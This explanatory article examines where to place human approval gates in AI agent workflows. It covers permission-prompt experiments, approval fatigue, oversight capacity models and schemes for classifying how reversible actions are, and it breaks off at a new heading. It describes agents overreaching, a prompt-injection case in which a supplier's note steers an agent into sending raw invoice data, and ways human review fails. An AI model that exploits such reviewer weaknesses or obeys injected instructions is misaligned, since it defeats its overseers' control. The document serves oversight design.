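# Where to place human refusal points in AI-assisted workflows

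## What is a human refusal point?

A human refusal point is a place in a workflow where the work waits for a person's decision, and where refusing still prevents the action from taking effect. Engineers usually call it an approval gate, or just a gate. Gates are much older than AI. A bank uses one, for example, when it holds every large transfer until a second employee signs for it. Companies now hand whole jobs to systems built on language models, and a single job can involve dozens or hundreds of separate actions, so somebody has to decide which of them, if any, should wait for a person.

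### Agents, tools and workflows

A language model on its own only produces text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how that text turns into action. Developers give the model access to tools, pieces of software that each perform an operation, such as looking up a record or sending a message. To use a tool, the model writes a request with the details filled in, known as a tool call. The surrounding software holds the passwords and keys and carries out the request, so the model never accesses the database or mail server directly.

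A human refusal point comes between a tool call and its execution, before anything has happened. The software shows the request to a person and carries it out only if that person approves.

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools. Weber uses the word more broadly, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's media and technology regulator wrote for companies that deploy agents, notes that there is no agreed definition. It instead lists common features: planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Tools matter for refusal because a system without them takes no action of its own that a person could stop.

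*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of published agent tools, sorts them by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. A tool for reading a file is therefore in a different class from a tool for trading cryptocurrency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls an agent's tools and permissions together its action space. How often the agent pauses for a person is a separate matter. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can set this by design, so that the same agent with the same tools consults its user before each action or never.

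A workflow is the whole series of steps that leads to one result. Weber reserves the term for processes whose order somebody set in advance, but the wider sense is more useful for placing gates because an agent that picks its steps as it goes can also delete a record. In a fixed process, a designer can put a gate between step 40 and step 41. If the agent chooses the order, nobody knows beforehand what step 41 will be, so the designer has to attach the gate to the tool. Every call that would charge a card, for example, then waits at the gate.

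### A job of about a hundred steps

Suppose a company that sells subscriptions has duplicates and old addresses in its customer records, and some of its prices are wrong. It asks an agent to fix both problems. The agent reads the records and the price list, drafts corrections, enters them in a copy of the database, and checks whether the copy's totals still agree. Nearly all of the hundred or so steps are like these. If one goes wrong, someone discards the draft or makes a fresh copy, and the company loses a little time.

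Four steps are different:

- The agent deletes the old records once the corrected copy has taken their place. The company keeps no other version of them.
- It charges the customers' cards at the corrected prices.
- It emails all customers about the changes.
- It publishes the new prices.

The company can compensate for the effects of these actions, for example by refunding a wrong charge or apologising for a wrong email, but it cannot restore things exactly to how they were after any of them.

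### What the waiting adds

Suppose one of the corrected prices has a misplaced decimal point. The agent is about to charge the cards, and a subscriber who owes $12 would pay $1,200.

At a refusal point, an employee sees the list of charges before any money moves, so if she says no, there is nothing to refund. A notification appears on her screen once charging has begun. She may notice the mistake, but the charges go through while she is reading. A log records what the agent did and when. The accountant can use it to find every customer who paid too much, and the company could hardly organise the refunds without it, but it doesn't prevent the charges. An emergency stop shuts the agent down, but the employee has to be watching at the right minute, and if she presses it halfway through the run, it spares only the customers who haven't yet been charged.

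The specification for the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It lists confirmation prompts, visual indicators that a tool is running, and logs for later audit as separate items. Each application's developers decide how to involve the user.

Feng and colleagues draw a similar line between people's roles. They describe a scale of five, starting with the operator, who runs the work and calls on the agent for help. The fourth is the approver, who signs off consequential actions, and the last is the observer. The observer can read the activity logs but can influence the agent only by pressing an emergency off-switch, so even a diligent, well-trained observer has no refusal point.

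An approve button does not guarantee a human refusal point either. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that proposes a code change. A reviewer reads the change in one place, but the agent's own process holds the credential for merging it into the main version, so the agent can merge without her. Before there were agents, the person who approved a merge typically held that credential herself. Logging the reviewer's approval does not fix this, because the log entry does not identify which version she saw, and nothing forces the software that merges the change to check the entry first.

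An agent may also bypass or lose track of a rule that exists only in its written instructions, such as "ask before you delete anything." For this reason, IMDA advises companies to enforce approvals in the surrounding system where they can.

A human check can also come too late to be a refusal point. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, distinguishes approval before execution from review afterwards, in which a person inspects the result before the work continues. A person reviewing afterwards can still refuse edits to a copy of the database, because the live records have not changed, but cannot refuse an email that has already gone to customers.

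A countdown that sends the email unless somebody objects within ten minutes is a doubtful case. It delays the effect, but if the employee is at lunch, the email goes out without anyone having decided to send it. IMDA recommends the opposite default, in which the system should deny the action when the human supervisor can't be reached.

A single approval may also cover more than one action. In CodeBuddy, a Tencent coding assistant that IMDA presents as a case study, permission to edit files lasts for the rest of the session. An employee who grants it has a refusal point at the start but none at the later edits. That may be sensible for editing files, but a count of the workflow's refusal points should include it only once.

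### Advice-only systems and agents

The simplest way to let a person refuse everything is to build a system that only gives advice. An article on air traffic control in SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety library, includes a scale of "levels of automation". The scale starts with no computer assistance. Higher up, the computer suggests several ways to do a task, and at level four it recommends one of them. The person still carries out the task at all of these levels. At level five, the computer carries out its recommendation, but only if the person approves.

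In the subscription company, an advice-only system would produce lines of text such as "replace this address," "charge this customer 12 dollars," or "send this message." An employee would read each line and decide whether to act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks from AI, notes that being able to describe an action does not make a system able to carry it out, although bad output can still do harm through the people it influences. Because the employee can refuse each line, the process has about a hundred refusal points that nobody had to design.

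By default, an agent with tools carries out each call by itself, except where somebody built a gate. If nobody built one, the employee sees the finished job. In Weber's comparison of current products, the user of a chat program judges each answer, automated business workflows may have optional checkpoints, and coding agents leave the user only the final result to judge. Weber also finds that when vendors went from calling their products copilots to calling them agents, the products moved from single steps that a user confirms to multi-step plans whose outcome the user sees.

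The drawback of this reversal is that if the developers overlook a tool's ability to send email, the tool can do so without human approval, and they may learn of the gap only when customers start writing back. An advice-only system cannot fail in quite this way, because an overlooked action does not happen until a person performs it. Anyone who looks at one step at a time will conclude that advice is safer.

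But the employee has a hundred steps to check, so the advice-only arrangement is a form of uniform review, which means asking a person to approve every action, or every action of a broad kind, whatever its consequences. An agent that pauses before each tool call is another form. In either case, well over ninety of the items in front of her can do no lasting harm, and she has to find the slipped decimal point among them with whatever attention she has left. Advice-only systems therefore run into the same limits of attention as a stream of approval requests, including approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person handles more requests. Typing a change in by hand may make her look at it more closely than clicking a button would, but it also uses up the time that the company hoped to save. If she pastes in each suggestion unread, she still has the power to refuse but is not using it.

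Under selective gating, the agent asks a person only at steps chosen for their consequences. The company's agent reads, drafts, edits the copy and tests it without a pause, and then waits four times. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that works this way. Its developers label each kind of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve or reject it first. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a second language model judges whether to ask.

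### Two questions about each step

To choose the steps, somebody has to tell them apart by what they do to the world. It helps to ask two things of each. Can the people responsible undo it with the means they have? And how far does its effect reach before anyone could stop it? IMDA treats reversibility as one of the factors in an agent's risk, and contrasts a meeting, which the agent can reschedule, with an email to someone outside the company. It warns separately about mistakes that propagate from one step into later ones. For the subscription company the answers look roughly like this:

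| Step | Can the company undo it? | How far does it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records and prices | There is nothing to undo | Nowhere, as long as the data stay inside the company |
| Drafting corrections | Yes, by discarding the draft | The draft |
| Editing the copy | Yes, by making a fresh copy | The copy |
| Testing the copy | Yes, by making a fresh copy | The copy |
| Deleting the old records | No | Everyone in the company who needs them |
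| Charging cards | No, though it can refund | The customers charged |
| Emailing all customers | No | Every customer |
| Publishing the prices | No, though it can correct the page | Anyone who reads or copies them |

The two questions can rank the steps differently. Deleting the customer records is as irreversible as any other step on the list, but its direct effect stays inside the company, while a wrong price can reach people the company doesn't know. The answers also depend on the company's circumstances. If it kept nightly backups of the records, it could restore them after a mistaken deletion, leaving only three steps it could not undo.

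## Why does asking about every step protect so little?

People who have to approve every step end up reading little of what they approve, because each check uses up some of their attention. If the subscription company skipped the sorting and had its employee approve all hundred steps, she would still be asked about the four irreversible ones, but she might approve them without reading them. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed 1,053 professional testers a dangerous command in the middle of their work, 910 of them approved it.

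### A dangerous command in every session

The experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automated check will make most of these decisions instead, and the experiment is part of the company's case for the switch.

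Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

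Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate model that judges an agent's actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well in short and long sessions. The testers had approved 800 of those 937. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the testers approved 110 and refused six, so adding their review to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands.

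Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A tester loses nothing by approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, and 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission requests in a controlled or isolated environment. People may well refuse at a higher rate than 13.6% when their own files are at stake. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

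The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. The post does not say how Anthropic chose when to show each command.

A block rate also doesn't show how often the classifier stops harmless work, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the version in use then wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment compares the classifier with typical reviewers, and a careful reviewer might do much better.

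But fatigue cannot be the only reason, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early on, before they had much chance to get tired.

### What users do when the prompts keep coming

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The earlier post put the figure at 93%.

Many users also limit the prompts they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run unprompted. Many of these rules cover far more than they seem to. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, also allows a Python script that deletes every file on the machine.

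*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had switched on "YOLO mode", which allows everything, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (A few reports fall into both groups.) A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

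Asking about every step can therefore end with no review at all. The subscription company's workflow may start with a hundred refusal points, but if the employee switches the prompts off on her second day, she loses all of them, including the four she needed.

### Perhaps the requests are harmless

A high approval rate might only show that most requests deserve approval. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands.

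Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves 99%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97% and will usually catch none of the ten. The careless reviewer has the lower approval rate, so you can tell almost nothing from the rate alone about how well people are checking. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become less careful or that Claude had become better at choosing its actions.

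To tell these apart, someone has to plant requests whose right answer they already know, as Anthropic did with its testers. Most of the 97% may well be harmless, but that can't explain why the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

People also approve harmful actions in real work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. This isn't a clean comparison, because the sample contains only flagged sessions and the users of each mode may have been doing different work.

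The objection is right about the approval rate, but it is also an argument against asking about every step. If nearly all the requests are harmless, the employee will rarely prevent any harm by reviewing them.

### Habituation and rare targets

People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which is called habituation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee who does read each request called it exhausting. Another said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster. Doctors similarly override drug alerts in prescribing software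 as a matter of routine.

Practitioners do try to save their attention for the requests that need it. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges. This amounts to selective gating by eye, but they first have to notice that the request is different from the thirty before it.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a target among other items on a screen and varied how often there was one to find. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

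*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the low prevalence effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

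In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the women screened in that period had cancer, counting the planted cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, they missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

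Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But the radiologists did worse in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them. This suggests that higher stakes alone would not have made the testers catch most of the commands in their experiment.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. It distinguished between searchers' ability to tell targets from other items and the amount of evidence they want before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on ability, but it made people demand much more evidence, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than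 in novices.

If approving commands works the same way, the employee could recognise a bad charge and still approve it, because after so many good ones she needs a stronger reason to say no. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right. The employee gets similar feedback each time she approves a command and nothing goes wrong. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments had people search images, not read code.

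Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked 60 people's attention during a search and attributed most misses to mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people answer too fast, and that letting them correct their answers easily reduces the misses. If so, an undo button would help in a document editor. It would not help an employee who approves a batch of card charges, because the money may already be moving when she realises her mistake half a second later.

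### Asking less often

Suppose the subscription company's agent makes one serious mistake in every ten runs, and the mistake always surfaces at one of the four irreversible steps. If the agent asks the employee to approve every step, she handles 1,000 requests over ten runs and should refuse one of them, or 0.1%. If it asks her only at the four irreversible steps, she handles 40 requests and should still refuse one, or 2.5%.

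That is 25 times higher, but 2.5% is still rare by the standards of the search experiments, and she will still mostly expect to say yes. The improvement also depends on asking at the right steps. If the designer leaves out the card charges and the mistake is in one of them, she has no chance of catching it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no benefit from asking people about fewer steps. Participants without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Some participants decided on all 18. For others, a model had already cleared eight harmless actions, so they decided on only ten, including all seven that overreached. Although most of the actions they saw should have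 been refused, this second group approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything.

Yan did not test this difference, and it may be chance. The study is also weak evidence about long sessions, because it had only 18 requests and the bad ones were not rare, at seven of the 18. But it does give a reason not to expect too much from a shorter list, since people who had only ten decisions to make, in a session of about 11 minutes, still approved nearly half of the actions that nobody had asked for.

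Part of the reason may be what the prompt shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that describes only this last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

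The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt of that kind. That fell to 43.3% when they also saw the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when the user's original instructions and a full log of events were added. The rate was lowest, at 24.2%, with a screen that combined the same facts and stated what the action would do. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the screen's further gain over the log was small enough that it could be due to chance. Approval of safe requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the best screen.

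| Study | Requests per person | Share that deserved a no | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, manual review | Varied, some above 50 | One request per session | 86.4% |
| Yan, asked about everything | 18 | 39% | 40.3% |
| Yan, asked after a model's screening | 10 | 70% | 46.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 50% | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 12 | 50% | 24.2% |

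The testers in the long sessions, where bad requests were rare, did worst by a wide margin. That fits the research on rare targets, but the studies used different people and tasks, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to rarity.

Asking less often helps most clearly by leaving time for better prompts, which take longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the screen that stated the consequence. At those speeds, the employee would spend about 27 minutes on a hundred conventional prompts and a little over two minutes on four of the fuller ones.

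### A reviewer with limited capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives a simple model of how asking for human approval more often can make a system less safe. A guard, here a set of rules backed by a language model, gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run without review, and the guard escalates the others to a human reviewer. A dangerous action can get through if the guard underrates it or if the reviewer is too tired to catch it.

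The reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on *n*, the number of requests so far:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review before they start to miss dangerous actions. Each request beyond *C* lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a floor of 20%. If *C* is 25, the chance is 100% up to the 25th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

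Turan ran this on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases. He labeled 83 of them dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. If the guard escalates all 125, the reviewer catches only one in five of the dangerous actions among the last 61, and 57% of all dangerous actions (about 47) get through. The best result comes from escalating 64% of the actions. The guard then lets some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is fresher for the rest, and 42% of the dangerous actions (about 35) get through in total.

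| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Fatigue produces this result. When Turan left fatigue out and treated a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a needless request, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

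However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve's shape, slope and floor rather than measuring them, and he says plainly that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. His fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which looks generous given that Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. The formula also leaves out rest, so a reviewer who goes home for the night is no better the next morning. And two-thirds of his actions are dangerous, far more than any real agent is likely to propose, which makes it risky to leave any of them unreviewed. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't guide anyone's settings. The model does show that if reviewers tire at anything like this rate, the safest number of requests is below the maximum. It also shows that reviewers with less capacity let more of the dangerous actions through, even at the best escalation rate.

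It also matters who decides what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious one called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Real reviewers might agree more or less often than these simulated ones. But a company that tells its agent to ask about anything "risky" can expect its staff to disagree about what that covers. They will find it easier to agree on a factual question, such as whether the customer records are backed up.

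## Which actions can be undone?

Whether people can undo an action depends on the tools and data they have, so the command's name is a poor guide. The subscription company can't undo the deletion of its old records because it has no backup.

Even an action as simple as closing a browser tab can't always be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, typed draft text into a web form, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the draft in an ordinary text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored it in a rich-text editor, which has buttons for formatting such as bold and italics. The researchers controlled the browsers in different ways, so the difference between them may not be due to the browsers alone. Still, an agent that knows only that it is about to "close tab" can't tell whether the user will lose her draft.

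In their paper, Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs, a Singapore company, propose labelling agents' tools by how far the tools' effects can be undone.

### What exact restoration takes

Under the scheme, an actor can restore an earlier state exactly only if three things are true:

- A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the earlier state in full.
- The actor can write that state back with the access it already has and without another person's help.
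- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the agent changes a customer's address in the live records and gets it wrong. Even if an audit log contains the old address, the agent can't restore it without permission to edit the record. Restoring it also won't bring back a letter that has already gone to the wrong house.

An agent cannot undo an action if it needs another person's help to do so. For example, if only the database administrator can restore a backup, the company can undo a deletion but the agent cannot. Whether the company can undo it matters more when deciding where to put a gate, because the company is the one that would lose the records. But if the agent deletes records by mistake at 2 a.m., they may stay missing until the administrator wakes up, and customers may notice before then.

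The scheme also assumes that each tool does what the agent requested. Nobody could tell from a delete command's label that the command is faulty and will remove twice as many records as it should.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest how freely an agent should act in each. The examples here apply the classes to the subscription company.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
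|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading the price list | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The actor can write back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Correcting an address in the database copy, with the earlier version saved | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Charging a card 50 cents too much, if a refund settles the matter | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
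| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting records that only the hosting provider can restore | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing all customers, or deleting the only copy of the records | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. R3 also covers changes to passwords, access rights and the availability of a service, even if reversing them takes only a moment.

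A call with several effects takes the class of its worst one, and an unclassified call counts as R4. This default is cautious, but if a company leaves many of its tools unlabelled, its agent will ask for approval for nearly everything, and the company will be back to uniform review.

One tool can belong to different classes depending on the call. For example, a tool that edits files may have a preview option that changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi allow a lower class for narrow cases like this, but they warn against guessing the class from how a command looks. A database query that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can still call a function that changes data.

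### Restoration and compensation

The line between R1 and R2 separates restoration from compensation. The subscriber who owed $12 and paid $1,200 can get the excess back. But the charge may have overdrawn her account and made her rent payment fail, and the refund doesn't reverse the bank's fee or the missed rent payment. A refund command therefore doesn't show that the consequences of a charge are limited. Waghmare and Sufi accept that compensation will leave some difference, but they want people to state in advance how much is acceptable and what the compensation costs.

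Their definition leaves open whether the result is fair, because the remaining difference has to be acceptable to the principal, their term for the actor whose authority and means of recovery are being assessed. Here the principal is the company or its agent, and the company may well be satisfied with a refund while the subscriber is still arguing with her bank.

Sometimes the difference is trivial. In one test with SQLite, a small database program, Waghmare and Sufi created a table that numbers its rows automatically and then deleted it. SQLite kept an empty internal table that it uses for the numbering. Creating such a table is therefore compensable but not restorable, because the database was not exactly as it had been.

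*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. An idempotent action, in the paper's sense, changes nothing outside the agent. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when deleting a file undoes its creation. A compensable action has no inverse, but a further step can lead to an acceptable result, as when a traveller cancels a booked ticket and pays a fee. An irreversible action has no compensation, or none without prohibitive cost. The classes resemble those behind the saga, a database technique from the 1980s that splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step to run if the job fails.

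The two schemes mostly agree, except on email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi call deliberately sending content to outsiders irreversible. An agent with some allowance for compensable mistakes could therefore email all the customers unsupervised under Zhai and colleagues' scheme, but would always need a person's permission under Waghmare and Sufi's.

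Zhai and colleagues also list a settled financial transaction as irreversible. That fits a bank transfer to a stranger who can no longer be reached, but a shop can usually refund a settled card charge. Whether a payment counts as reversible depends on who holds the money afterwards and whether they will return it.

### Disclosure

When placing refusal points, it is safer to treat a sent email as something that can't be undone. Suppose the agent emails every customer the wrong prices, and the company manages to delete the message from every mailbox. The customers who read it still know what it said, some have cancelled their subscriptions, and one has posted a screenshot on a forum.

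A disclosure puts information in places the company doesn't control. A backup can't undo that, because it only replaces missing information. Waghmare and Sufi let a company lower the class of other actions if it records a reason, but never the class of a disclosure.

When a company changes a leaked password, that is also compensation. The change stops anyone from using the old password from then on, but it doesn't undo anything someone already did with it.

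Notifications that a change triggers as a side effect are harder to classify. When the agent corrects an address, the company's software may automatically email the customer to confirm it. Waghmare and Sufi's specification classifies the correction by whether someone can restore the record, and disregards the email. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification as a disclosure will give many tools a higher class. Their rule seems sensible for an address confirmation, but it would be a bad one for a price change that automatically notifies every subscriber, because the notification causes most of the harm.

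### Restoring an old copy can erase new work

Even when the company has a full copy and permission to restore it, restoring it can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, sometimes let a second person edit the file afterwards, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's changes.

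| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole copy | Put it back only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

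Tests of each combination on four versions of the file gave the same result every time. Whenever a colleague had edited the file, restoring the whole copy destroyed the colleague's work. Leaving the file alone protects that work but also leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person corrects it.

One test used Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. The agent saved a change as a commit, Git's unit of saved work, and a colleague then saved another commit on top of it. The undo command in the test steps back by one commit, so it took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. In another test, the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. The undo restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress.

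The SQLite result is the most troubling for anyone who checks recoveries automatically. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the colleague's row. The database now matched its original state, so a check that only compared the database before and after would have passed this as a perfect recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi got better results with more careful methods. Before the agent changed a value in a table, they saved the old value. They then reversed the change with an update that applied only if nobody had altered that row since the agent did. This restored the value without disturbing a colleague's edit to a different row. If the colleague had edited the same row, the update did nothing.

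These were small tests on made-up files, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to probe weak points. The tests therefore show that an undo can erase someone's work, but not how often that happens in practice. They also didn't cover the colleague editing at the same moment as the undo, which could cause further trouble. The careful recovery methods were part of the test set-up. Waghmare and Sufi's software can check that a saved copy exists, but it doesn't make the copy or carry out the recovery.

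The subscription company could easily run into the same problem. Suppose the employee discovers on Thursday that the agent's corrected records are full of errors, and she replaces them with Monday's records. Everyone who subscribed on Tuesday or Wednesday would then be missing. To avoid this, she would have to restore only the records the agent changed, and check each one for later changes by customers or colleagues.

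### Older definitions of reversibility

Researchers in AI planning, which deals with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, define reversibility without mentioning colleagues at all. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, represent the world at any moment as a state *s*, the set of facts that are true. An action *a* needs certain facts to hold before it can run, and it then adds some facts and deletes others. The result is a new state, *a*[*s*]. The action is reversible if some sequence of actions π leads back:

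π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

In the version they study, the same sequence of actions has to undo the original action from every state in a chosen set where that action can run. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on which states are in the set. Suppose deleting requires the records to be in the database and removes them, while restoring requires a backup and puts them back. If every state in the set has a backup, deletion is reversible because restoring always works. If the set also contains a state where the records exist without a backup, restoring fails after a deletion from that state, so deletion is not reversible.

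Under the planning definition, whether an action is reversible therefore also depends on which other actions are available. But in this model only the planner's actions change the world, so nobody else can add a row to the table between the mistake and the undo, and deleting the table counts as fully undoing the mistake. The model also leaves out what customers have learned, unless someone includes their knowledge among the facts.

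In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, researchers tend to treat reversibility as a matter of degree. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable an earlier state *s* is from the present state *s′* as the best chance of ever getting back:

reachability = max over π of P(*N* < ∞)

Here π is a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, and *N* is the number of steps the policy takes to return from *s′* to *s*. A second version uses the expected value of γ^*N*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so a longer return gets a lower score. If γ is 0.9 and the system can certainly return in ten steps, the score is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

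Researchers have proposed different ways for a system to estimate these chances. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes earlier work in which a system learned a separate policy for resetting its surroundings, and judged whether it had done something irreversible by how likely that policy was to succeed. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, use the order of events instead. If two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably happened between them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that methods of this kind only consider a fixed period and so miss reversals that take longer. For example, a system that watched the subscription company for an hour would see many charges and perhaps no refunds.

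*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they run, also treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Learning reversibility from experience suits a simulator better than a live customer database, because the agent may have to delete data to find out whether it can be restored. An advantage of labels like Waghmare and Sufi's is that people can write them before the agent acts.

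### How common are irreversible actions?

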